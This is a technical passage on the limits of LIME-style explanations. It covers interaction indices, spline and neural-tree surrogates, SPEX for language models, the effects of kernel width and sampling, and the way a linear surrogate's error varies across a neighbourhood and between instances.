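A complete list of features can be useless too. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it by inspecting the weights. In one of their experiments, people used short lists to improve a classifier. It had been trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it relied on coincidental patterns in the data. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw ten words for each of ten posts and marked the words that the classifier should not use. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of worker time in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on websites from outside the dataset. Single features were informative in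 this task, as they were with the snow behind the wolves.

Controlled studies have measured how an explanation's length affects the people using it. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked participants to check whether a recommendation for an imaginary alien followed from a set of 2, 6 or 10 lines of if-then rules. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds when the recommendations were recipes and 3.3 seconds when they were medicines, and slightly lowered participants' ratings of the explanation. Accuracy barely fell, but participants had been told to put accuracy before speed. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a follow-up, predicts that people short of time would make more errors instead of taking longer. The exact times may not apply to bar charts of feature weights, since participants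 were reading rules.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explanations of image models built from named concepts. The largest group of participants in that work preferred fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. In experiments with 3,800 participants, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people could best predict a model's output when they could see inside it and it had few features. But seeing inside the model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. These participants saw the actual model, whereas LIME's reader sees a surrogate, and predicting the surrogate is useful only if it behaves like f.

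The evidence that people leave long explanations unread is weaker. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the vast majority of its participants did not read every explanation in detail, but it does not attribute this to length. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small devices, 30 participants complained of too much text, while 24 liked the extra detail in the unstructured explanations. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which complete explanations were important for helping people understand a recommender system accurately.

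According to the psychology research that Koriche and colleagues cite, people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can reason about only four or five that interact. Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested the limit on interacting items in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), the researchers gave 30 academics bar graphs of interacting variables and asked them to complete written descriptions of the interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and with five-way interactions the academics did no better than chance.

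This limit is a good reason not to show people complicated interactions, but it doesn't justify showing four joint causes as four separate bars. The condition "all four must be present" is much simpler than the arbitrary patterns in Halford's graphs. Narayanan and colleagues note that an item in memory can be a group of smaller ones, so a reader might remember the whole condition as one item. In their experiments, participants answered 12 to 15 seconds faster when a combination was written out wherever it was needed than when the explanation first defined a new term for it, which suggests that such a condition should be written out in full.

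## Explanations that include interactions

A LIME surrogate with one weight per feature can't represent a condition such as "all four must be present", so LIME's explanation can't include it. The simplest fix is to add a term for each pair of features.

### Product terms

For the spam filter that looks for "free" and "prize", the surrogate becomes

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + w_{12}\, z_1 z_2$$

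There are four combinations of the two words and four coefficients to choose, so a least-squares fit reproduces every rule exactly:

| Rule | Constant | "free" | "prize" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly one (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

R² is 1 for all four rules. The weights no longer depend on p or on the kernel width, as long as all four combinations occur among the copies.

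Explanations that include interactions are harder to read, though. The weight of "free" is now its effect when "prize" is absent, but the email contains both words. Under OR, a reader has to add the +1 for "free" and the −1 for the interaction to see that deleting "free" would change nothing. The weights also depend on how the features are coded. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 when a word is deleted and 0 when it is present, OR becomes $1 - r_1 r_2$ and AND becomes $1 - r_1 - r_2 + r_1 r_2$.

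The number of terms is a bigger problem. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 features and 499,500 for a document of 1,000 words. Ordinary least squares needs at least as many copies as coefficients, so 1,000 copies are enough for 20 features but far too few for 1,000. A lasso can still pick out a few important pairs, but some irrelevant pairs will also correlate with f's output by chance. With 1,000 copies and half a million irrelevant pairs, the strongest of these chance correlations would typically be about 0.15. In the fraud example, each of the four joint causes has a correlation of only 0.24 at p = 0.5.

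Adding pairs is also not enough for that example. At p = 0.5, the best fit with pairs gives each joint cause a weight of −0.25, each of their six pairs +0.25 and the free email account +0.2. R² rises from 0.37 to 0.72, and the surrogate's score for the payment rises from 0.51 to 0.89, closer to the true 1.2. But the explanation now has eleven weights, and a reader could wrongly conclude from the negative ones that a new device on its own counts against fraud. A four-way product would fit exactly, but 20 features form 4,845 possible sets of four.

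### Shapley interaction indices

Game theory has its own measure of interaction. Let T be a set of features that are present, not including i and j, and write f(T) for the output when only the features in T are present. The joint effect of i and j is the part of their combined effect that their separate effects do not explain:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) + f(T)$$

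The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all possible sets T:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

The weight of T is the probability of drawing it by choosing a size at random, from 0 to n − 2, and then choosing a random set of that size. In the spam example there are no other features, so T is empty and its weight is 1. The index is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. It is 0 if each word adds half and −2 for XOR. A positive index means the words do more together than separately, and a negative one means they partly replace or cancel each other.

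The index separates rules that have identical Shapley values, but the index and those values together may not add up to the change in the output. Under AND, the two Shapley values of 0.5 already account for the full rise from 0 to 1, so adding the index brings the total to 2. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) found in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that this mismatch can exaggerate interactions or give them signs that look wrong.

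The proposed replacement, the Shapley-Taylor index, makes the scores for single features and combinations add up to the total. The user sets a maximum size for the combinations. If the maximum is two, a feature's own score is the change in the output when that feature is added to an empty input. A pair's score is its joint effect when the features that come before both members are already present, averaged over random orderings of the features.

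*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses the coefficients of a surrogate model as interaction scores. The surrogate is a polynomial with product terms up to a chosen size, fitted with the weights that produce Shapley values in a linear fit. It must match the original model exactly when all features are present and when none are.

With two features, both methods give the product coefficients in the table above. They differ when f contains a larger combination than the explanation allows. Suppose that f is 1 only if three features are all present, and that the explanation may use only single features and pairs:

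| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all six scores | Sum of scores when two features are present (true output 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.17 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.17 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.17 |

Faith-Shap comes closer to the true output when two features are present, but it gives each feature a negative score even though no feature has any effect alone. Shapley-Taylor gives single features a score of zero here. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed it this way to keep the effects of larger combinations out of the scores for smaller ones. They accept that the effects are concentrated in the largest combinations allowed, and that allowing larger ones makes the explanation longer.

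Tsai and colleagues argue that this rule distorts both kinds of score. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Nobody achieves anything alone, so Shapley-Taylor gives every individual zero. It must then divide the group's total of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, so each gets +0.1, as if working together helped. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used in the example. Faith-Shap is the better choice for predicting f's output on altered inputs, while Shapley-Taylor is better for finding out what a feature does by itself.

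Calculating interactions exactly from the definitions requires f's output for every subset of the features, about a million subsets for 20 features. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore choose features with high individual scores first and calculate interactions only among those. Like LIME's feature selection, this shortcut can drop features whose interaction matters. The mismatched billing and delivery countries, for example, both have a Shapley value of zero, so the method could drop them before it looks for their interaction.

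### Splines, neural trees and programs

Another option is to replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible model that can learn interactions without a list of candidate terms. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) does this with splines, in a method called HF-LIME. Its surrogate is a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, 660 − credit score), which is zero above a score of 660 and rises steadily as the score falls below that. Products of hinges represent interactions, such as a low score combined with a large loan.

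HF-LIME also changes the sampling. It picks a random direction from the instance and then a distance, with probabilities that follow the kernel, so most of the copies fall where the kernel gives high weight and need no reweighting.

Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease), with three kinds of black-box model and six kernel widths. They measured the surrogate's root mean squared error on 50,000 new copies of each instance. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. But LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, reduced the error by 47%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the sampling, and the splines reduced the remaining error by about a third. The new copies came from the sampler that HF-LIME and LEMON use, which may have put LIME at a disadvantage.

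The benefit of the splines varied a lot. At LIME's default kernel width, they roughly halved LEMON's error for a random forest on the wine data, from 0.124 to 0.065. For a neural network on the credit data, the error fell only from 0.321 to 0.308, and for a neural network on the breast cancer data it rose from 0.228 to 0.287.

A better surrogate may not explain the model any better. HF-LIME treats each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and adds up the coefficients that involve the same feature or interaction. It counts the coefficient of the hinge at 660 even for an applicant with a credit score of 700, who is on the hinge's flat side. Shrestha and colleagues say that splines are about as interpretable as linear regression, but their experiments measure only the surrogate's error and how much it varies.

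*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) introduces NDT-LIME, which fits an ordinary decision tree to the copies and converts it into a small neural network with one neuron for each split and one for each leaf. Smooth functions replace the tree's yes/no thresholds, and further training then adjusts the splits and the leaf values together.

The black-box model in their experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives R² for three surrogates, along with GLIME, a variant of LIME that keeps the linear surrogate but draws its copies according to the kernel:

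| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural tree | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
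| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |

The neural tree beat the plain linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, all but Ames Housing, and by a very large margin on California Housing. GLIME beat the neural tree on Ames Housing and Breast Cancer, so choosing better copies can help more than choosing a more flexible surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also varied the number of hidden layers in the black-box model. With three or more, the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2, while the neural tree's stayed much higher.

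The added flexibility made explanations less repeatable on some datasets. On Digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same instance was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that is little help to someone who runs the method only once.

They say that a user can trace a path through the tree to extract a rule, which would show how features combine. But they also define the explanation as the surrogate's gradient, which again has one number per feature and so doesn't show any interactions the surrogate has learned.

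The short programs that Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin proposed in 2016 would avoid this problem, because the surrogate and the explanation are the same text. A program could describe the fraud model exactly in two lines, one for the four joint causes and one for the free email account. But the right program is hard to find. With 20 yes/no features, each of which a condition can require, forbid or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion possible conditions, even before a program combines several.

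### Interactions in language models

Inputs to language models can have hundreds or thousands of parts, far too many to search every combination. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) still uses a sparse linear surrogate. It treats passages of the model's context as features, removes some of them, and records how likely the model is to produce its original answer without them. A lasso then gives each passage a weight. As with the two words in the spam filter, two passages can get the same weights whether the model needs both or could answer from either one. The difference is important to someone checking the answer, because a mistake in one passage matters much more if the model needs both.

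*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions directly. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word one weight mark "never" and "fails" each as positive, while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction between them.

SPEX writes f as a weighted sum of parity terms, one for each set of features. A parity term is +1 if an even number of its features are present and −1 if the number is odd. The coefficients of these terms are called the Fourier transform of f. A text of n words has $2^n$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these belong to small sets.

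The method finds the large coefficients by choosing carefully which words to mask:

1. It masks the text in structured patterns that add the coefficients together in groups, typically 256 of them. It repeats this with three different groupings.
2. It shifts each pattern by masking some extra words and restoring others. A coefficient changes sign or keeps it depending on which words are in its set, so the sequence of signs identifies the set. SPEX reads this sequence with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications, which tolerates some noise from the smaller coefficients in the group.
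3. When it has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other groupings. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its group, where SPEX can identify it in turn.

With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five features, although there are about 75 million sets of five. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

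Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions that require a model to combine information from a text. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single weight. For one question about a 128-sentence text, the most important three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

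The match with human annotations is encouraging, but *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a flat set of text, while SPEX returns logical combinations. The annotations can therefore confirm that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it correctly identified how the model combined them.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original problem. This hypothesis is more specific than what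 the SHAP values offer, and rewording the puzzle could test it.

The number of model runs needed is still a serious problem. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by about a factor of ten. It masks words at random, trains boosted decision trees to imitate the language model's outputs, and then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the language model again.

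Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a lasso with one weight per feature. Removing the features it picked also changed the output over 20% more than removing the lasso's choices, which shows that ignoring interactions can lead to selecting the wrong features. In the same experiments, SPEX picked more influential features than the lasso on only one of the four datasets, with 5,300 runs for an input of 100 features and proportionate numbers for other lengths.

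ProxySPEX works because when a combination of features has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues found that this held for over 80% of the subsets with one feature fewer in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns one split at a time. However, the parity terms themselves produce some of this pattern. If f is 1 only when four features are all present, all 16 subsets of those features have coefficients of the same size, even though no smaller combination has any effect.

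The approach is weaker when an interaction has no such family. For the two countries that must match, f has a large coefficient for the pair and none for either country, so splitting on either one first does not improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on functions like this.

### Longer explanations, same missing boundary

ProxySPEX keeps about 200 coefficients to preserve its accuracy on the sentiment and image-captioning tasks, while LIME's bar chart might show six or ten. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that working through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to parse than single weights. Both groups call for better visualisations. Showing only the few largest interactions would shorten the list but lose some of the fidelity that interactions were included to provide.

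An explanation that includes interactions can be short and perfectly faithful and still leave readers unsure where it applies. For the toy model's score of "This movie is not bad", a surrogate with product terms matches the model on every copy of the sentence that LIME can make, and correctly shows that "not" reverses "bad". But it doesn't show what "not" would do in "This movie is not good".

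## Which neighbourhood the weights describe

LIME's weights are averages over a neighbourhood, so whether they hold for another sentence or loan applicant depends on which inputs that neighbourhood contained. Four settings determine the neighbourhood: the readable features, the rule that generates the copies, the distance measure and the kernel width. The bar chart shows the features but not the other three settings.

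### What counts as a change

LIME's version for tables records only whether each value in a copy is still in the applicant's range, so a value that crosses a boundary by one dollar counts as changed. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that a copy can therefore count as far from the applicant even when their values are almost the same.

The ranges also determine what each weight compares. Suppose the four ranges for credit score average 600, 650, 700 and 750 points, and f adds 0.001 for every point. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for linear models, an applicant in the second range gets a weight of −0.033, because 650 is about 33 points below the average of the other three ranges. An applicant in the third range gets +0.033. Two applicants with scores of 674 and 676 may therefore see bars pointing in opposite directions, although f adds the same amount per point for both. Garreau and von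 Luxburg suggest that jumps at the boundaries could explain why other researchers had found LIME's explanations unstable. They advise anyone who cares about exact values to use more ranges, or none.

For images, the features depend on the algorithm that cuts the picture into patches. *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, warns that the choice of patches has a large influence on the explanation. Someone who wants a different explanation can get one by changing the patches, without changing the model.

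### Where the copies come from

By default, the version of LIME for tables doesn't draw its copies from close to the instance. In the copy of the code published as Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, LIME picks each column's range according to how common the range is in the training data, whatever the instance looks like. Two applicants who ask the same lender for an explanation therefore get copies drawn from the same distribution. Only the coding of the copies as 0s and 1s, and the kernel weights that follow from it, differ between them. If the user turns the ranges off, the copies centre on the average of the training data, unless the user also chooses to centre them on the instance.

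Most copies are therefore very different from the applicant. In a table with 20 columns, a copy matches the applicant's range in five columns on average. About 1.4% of copies match in at least half the columns. About one in 260,000 matches in 15 or more, so a standard run of 5,000 copies will almost never include one.

Drawing each column separately also breaks any correlation between columns. If the table contains age and years of employment, some copies will describe 22-year-olds with 30 years in the same job. According to the LMU slides, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can exploit this by training a classifier to recognise unrealistic inputs, then using a biased model for real applications and an unbiased one for the rest. LIME's copies mostly go to the unbiased model, so the explanation hides the bias.

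LIME has a similar problem with images. It replaces patches with a reference, such as black or the patch's average colour, so every copy lies somewhere between the picture and a blanked-out version of it. Tan, Tian and Li found in *GLIME* that copies of ImageNet photographs were typically about 0.7 times as far from the original as an image whose pixel values are all zero. They also found that changing the reference changes the explanation.

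### How local the default kernel is

The kernel is supposed to make up for this by giving close copies more weight. The code on Hugging Face uses

$$\pi = \sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{\text{width}^2}\right)}, \qquad \text{width} = 0.75\sqrt{d}$$

where d is the number of columns. D is the Euclidean distance, so D² is again the number of columns that have changed, m. Substituting the default width gives

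$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{1.125\,d}\right)$$

The weight depends only on the share of columns that have changed. With 20 columns, the width is about 3.35 and the weights are as follows:

| Columns changed, out of 20 | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 15 (typical) | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.41 |

A copy that differs from the applicant in every column still gets 41% of the weight of one that matches in every column. Weighting by the kernel reduces the average number of changed columns only from 15 to 14.8. Under the default settings, the neighbourhood is close to the whole range of the training data.

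The same width can mean different things in different sources. The software's formula has a square root that the 2016 paper's formula lacks, so a width of 3.35 in the software corresponds to a σ of 4.74 in the paper. Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as √(0.75d), which would be 3.87 for 20 columns. In DIANNA, a Python package that wraps LIME, *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the width to 25 regardless of the number of columns. At that width, even a copy with all 20 columns changed gets a weight of 0.98.

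A width is also meaningless without a distance measure. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, explained a random forest trained on breast-cancer data with 30 columns. They compared the Euclidean distance with the Manhattan distance, which for 0s and 1s is the number of changed columns. When they switched to the Manhattan distance but kept the default width, an index of how well repeated runs agreed fell from 99.4 to 9.5, and a feature's place in the ranking shifted by 8.7 on average. When they changed the width to 0.75 × 30 to match the new distance, the index returned to 99.4 and the average shift was 0.2.

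This follows from the kernel formula. A typical copy has 22 or 23 changed columns, so D² is about 22.5 with the Euclidean distance but about 506 with the Manhattan distance. At the default width, switching from Euclidean to Manhattan lowers the typical weight from 0.51, which makes the neighbourhood almost global, to about 0.0000003, which leaves it almost empty.

### When the kernel is too wide

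With a wide kernel, the surrogate describes the model's overall trend. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online book from LMU, showed this with a random forest trained on two features. One was noise and the other had a wave-shaped effect, so the right slope depended on where along the wave the instance lay. Kopper turned off the ranges and varied only the kernel width. For one instance on a falling part of the wave, a width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which fitted the curve well, but a width of 2 gave a slope of +0.64. The two explanations therefore disagree about whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

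Widths of 0.5, 1 and 2 all gave lines that followed the overall trend. LIME's default formula gives a width of 1.06 for two features, well within that range.

The width matters less for simpler models. When Kopper explained a linear model, all but very small widths gave the right coefficients, as expected when the local and global trends are the same. In another simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and no effect above it. LIME recovered the correct slope only for widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Wider kernels gave a slope closer to 2.5, the average over both sides, which was wrong for every instance. When the slope changed direction twice, the range of acceptable widths was even narrower.

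Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, had already found the same effect with a different setting, the spread of the copies around the instance. They generated data with eight features and divided it into six regions using a decision tree that split on the first three. Within each region, a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one instance from each region.

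LIME mostly chose the features that the tree had used for splitting, even where other features determined the label. For an instance in the last region, Zhang and colleagues cut the spread of the copies to a tenth. LIME then chose the three features that mattered there and stopped choosing feature 0, one of the splitting features. In a second test with boosted trees, it also recovered the local features, but feature 0 still appeared.

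The test is artificial, but the right answer is known. With the standard spread, a user would have seen three plausible features and had no reason to suspect that they described the wrong region. Zhang and colleagues counted this sensitivity to settings as one of three sources of uncertainty in LIME. The others are the randomness of the copies and the fact that explanations of the same model can look sensible for one input and arbitrary for the next. For a text classifier with 92% accuracy, LIME consistently picked relevant words such as "crypto" for one document and uninformative words for another.

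### When the kernel is too narrow

Narrowing the kernel removes the influence of distant copies, but it may leave too few copies to fit a linear model. In Kopper's simulations, the weights varied greatly between runs when the width was below 0.1.

LIME's version for tables also distorts the weights by using ridge regression for its final fit. This adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls each weight towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the penalty had no visible effect with 5,000 copies and a reasonably wide kernel. But a narrower kernel gives the copies less weight without reducing the penalty. With 20 columns, the 5,000 copies have a combined weight of about 2,600 at the default width, 4.6 at a width of 1, and about 0.000004 at a width of 0.5. At a width of 0.5, the penalty far outweighs the error in matching f, so every bar shrinks to nearly zero.

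When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model trained on wine data, the weights approached zero as the kernel narrowed. They present this as a property of the least-squares formula, but the penalty is a more likely cause, because their result for linear models does not contain the kernel width. A reader who sees tiny bars may conclude that no feature matters, when the software had too little data.

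Between the two extremes, the weight of one wine feature changed sign as the width varied. Garreau and von Luxburg call this worrying. They recommend a large width to avoid it and consider the default satisfactory. Kopper recommends the smallest width that still gives stable weights. These recommendations conflict because they serve different purposes. A wide kernel gives repeatable weights, but they describe the model in general. Describing how the model treats one applicant requires a narrower kernel, which gives noisier weights.

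Kopper's rule was also hard to follow with real data. Kopper trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and recorded which three features LIME chose at widths from almost 0 to 20. At small widths, most features were almost equally likely to appear. At large widths, LIME always chose temperature and humidity, together with either season or wind speed. For a few days, the explanation seemed both stable and local within a narrow range of intermediate widths. For other days, LIME's choices changed directly from nearly random to the features it chose at large widths. Kopper could not identify an explanation that was certainly both stable and local.

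Fidelity does not help much in choosing a width either, because almost any line fits well when the neighbourhood contains little more than the instance.

### Methods that choose the neighbourhood differently

Tan and colleagues proposed GLIME in 2023 to deal with narrow kernels. They calculated that for a picture with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, a copy with half its patches missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy with one patch missing gets only about 10⁻⁷. GLIME draws its copies according to the kernel, so all of them can count equally. One version, GLIME-Binomial, is designed to produce exactly the same weights as LIME but should need far fewer copies. Another, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture itself and so needs no reference.

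Tan and colleagues tested the methods on an ImageNet picture with 16,384 copies and two random seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two explanations was 0.38 for LIME, 1.00 for GLIME-Binomial and 0.95 for GLIME-Gauss.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Under Tan and colleagues' formula, GLIME-Binomial removes each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^{1/σ²}), which is about one in nine million at σ = 0.25. If the experiment followed this formula, all 16,384 samples in a run on a picture with 60 patches would most likely be identical to the original, so two runs would be expected to give the same explanation.

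The diagnosis of LIME may also be too harsh, because it assumes that distance depends on the number of missing patches. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the image software as using a cosine distance with the same width of 0.25. With that distance, a copy missing half its patches keeps about half its weight. GLIME's more useful contribution is the general idea of drawing copies from the intended region, which also accounted for most of the improvement in the HF-LIME experiments.

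*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar et al., 2023) introduces LINEX, which fits the surrogate to several neighbourhoods of the same instance and favours effects that hold in all of them. If a feature's effect abruptly changes direction near the instance, LINEX tends to give the feature a weight of zero. This makes the explanation more stable and protects readers from a weight that would mislead them a short distance away. But a feature with a large effect that changes direction then looks the same as one the model ignores.

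A third approach is to move the neighbourhood to where the decision changes. If an applicant is far from the boundary between approval and rejection, most nearby copies get the same decision, and a surrogate fitted to them may get the boundary badly wrong. Laugel and colleagues (2018), as cited in the LMU slides, instead find the closest input that gets a different decision and sample around it.

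Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, take this further. Their method works in three steps:

1. It adds a small amount of noise to the instance to create 150 starting points.
2. It searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision at each starting point. From there, it searches for the smallest change that flips the decision back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary.
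3. It fits a logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, to the 300 points and uses its weights as the explanation.

Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets with three kinds of neural network. The best version had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. Versions of ABLE had the highest R² in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. For one network trained to classify forest cover, the gap was 0.972 to 0.026. Stability improved less: when they added a little noise to the instance, the top five features before and after overlapped by an average of 0.901 to 0.932 for the versions of ABLE, 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME.

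The R² figures for ABLE and LIME can't be compared fairly, because each method was scored on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lay within a distance of 0.2 from the instance, after scaling every column to a standard deviation of 1. With 30 columns, that means a typical change of about 0.04 standard deviations per column. LIME's test points came from its own sampling procedure, which covers a far larger region, where a linear model is much harder to fit well. The results show that ABLE's surrogate matches the network very closely near the instance, but not how LIME would have done on the same points.

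Three of the four versions of ABLE also need the network's gradients, so they can't explain a true black box. The fourth, which uses only the model's outputs, had an average R² of 0.831.

Unlike LIME's weights, ABLE's describe the part of the decision boundary nearest the applicant, which may be far from her if the model rejected her with high confidence. They help an applicant who wants to know what separates her from an approval, but are less useful if she wants to know why her score was so low.

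### No edge for the reader to see

None of these methods gives the reader a boundary within which to use the weights. ABLE has a radius, but it limits only the starting points, and the pairs that determine the weights can lie outside it. LIME's neighbourhood has no edge, because the kernel never gives a copy a weight of exactly zero. If "Euclidean distance, width 3.35" were printed under the chart, a specialist could see that the explanation was nearly global, but a loan officer still wouldn't know whether to use the weights for the next applicant. Methods with a certified region are meant to provide that information.

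The surrogate gives the same score, 0.68, to every applicant who falls within all three ranges in the first example's chart. The weights describe how the score changes, on average, for applicants outside those ranges. But the ranges label the bars, so a loan officer might reasonably mistake them for the conditions under which the weights apply.

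## How accuracy varies inside the neighbourhood

Even if LIME's neighbourhood had a visible boundary, a single fidelity figure would not show the error at particular points inside it, including the instance itself. It also would not show how much the fit varies between instances. Average fidelity over a thousand loan applicants can be good even if some of their explanations are badly wrong.

### A straight line through a curve

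Suppose a model has one numerical feature, x, and computes f(x) = x². The instance is x = 1, and the copies lie evenly between 0 and 2, with equal weight. The best-fitting line is g(x) = 2x − 2/3. Its R² is 0.94, which most people would call a good fit.

At the instance, f is 1 but the line gives 1.33. The error at any point is

$$f(x) - g(x) = (x-1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The error is zero at two points, about 0.42 and 1.58. Between them the line is too high, most of all at x = 1. Outside them it is too low, and the error reaches its maximum of 0.67 at both ends of the neighbourhood. The line is more accurate at about 82% of the points in the neighbourhood than at the instance.

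People also use a weight to predict changes. With a weight of 2, raising x from 1 to 2 should add 2 to the output, but it adds 3. Lowering x from 1 to 0 should subtract 2, but it subtracts only 1. In general, if x changes by d from 1, the predicted change is 2d and the true change is 2d + d², so the error is d², which is tiny when d is small.

The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of both errors at different distances from the instance:

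| Distance from x = 1 | Error in the output | Error in the predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The weight estimates the effect of small changes well and large changes poorly, but the line's outputs are most accurate some distance from the instance.

A reader can't tell any of this from the weight. The function 4x − 4/3 − x² bends the other way, but its best-fitting line is also 2x − 2/3, with the same R² of 0.94. Here, raising x from 1 to 2 adds only 1, and lowering it to 0 subtracts 3. The two fits match because a straight line can't represent the bend, which remains in the errors.

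Halving the width of the neighbourhood makes every error a quarter as large but leaves the pattern of errors unchanged. At the original width, lowering the line by 1/3 makes it exact at the instance, but R² falls to 0.86 and the error at the ends rises to 1. By fidelity alone, the original line is therefore the better explanation, even though it is wrong at the instance.

### From one instance to the next

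The same curve shows how the fit can vary between instances. Suppose that each neighbourhood extends 1 unit either side of its instance:

| Instance | Weight | Average squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0.089 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 0.089 | 0.94 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 0.089 | 0.99 |

The squared errors are equal because the curve bends by the same amount everywhere. R² differs because it measures those errors relative to how much f varies in each neighbourhood. The R² of 0 at x = 0 is a useful warning, because the weight there is zero even though moving x by 1 in either direction raises the output by 1. The average R² of 0.64 doesn't describe any of the three instances.

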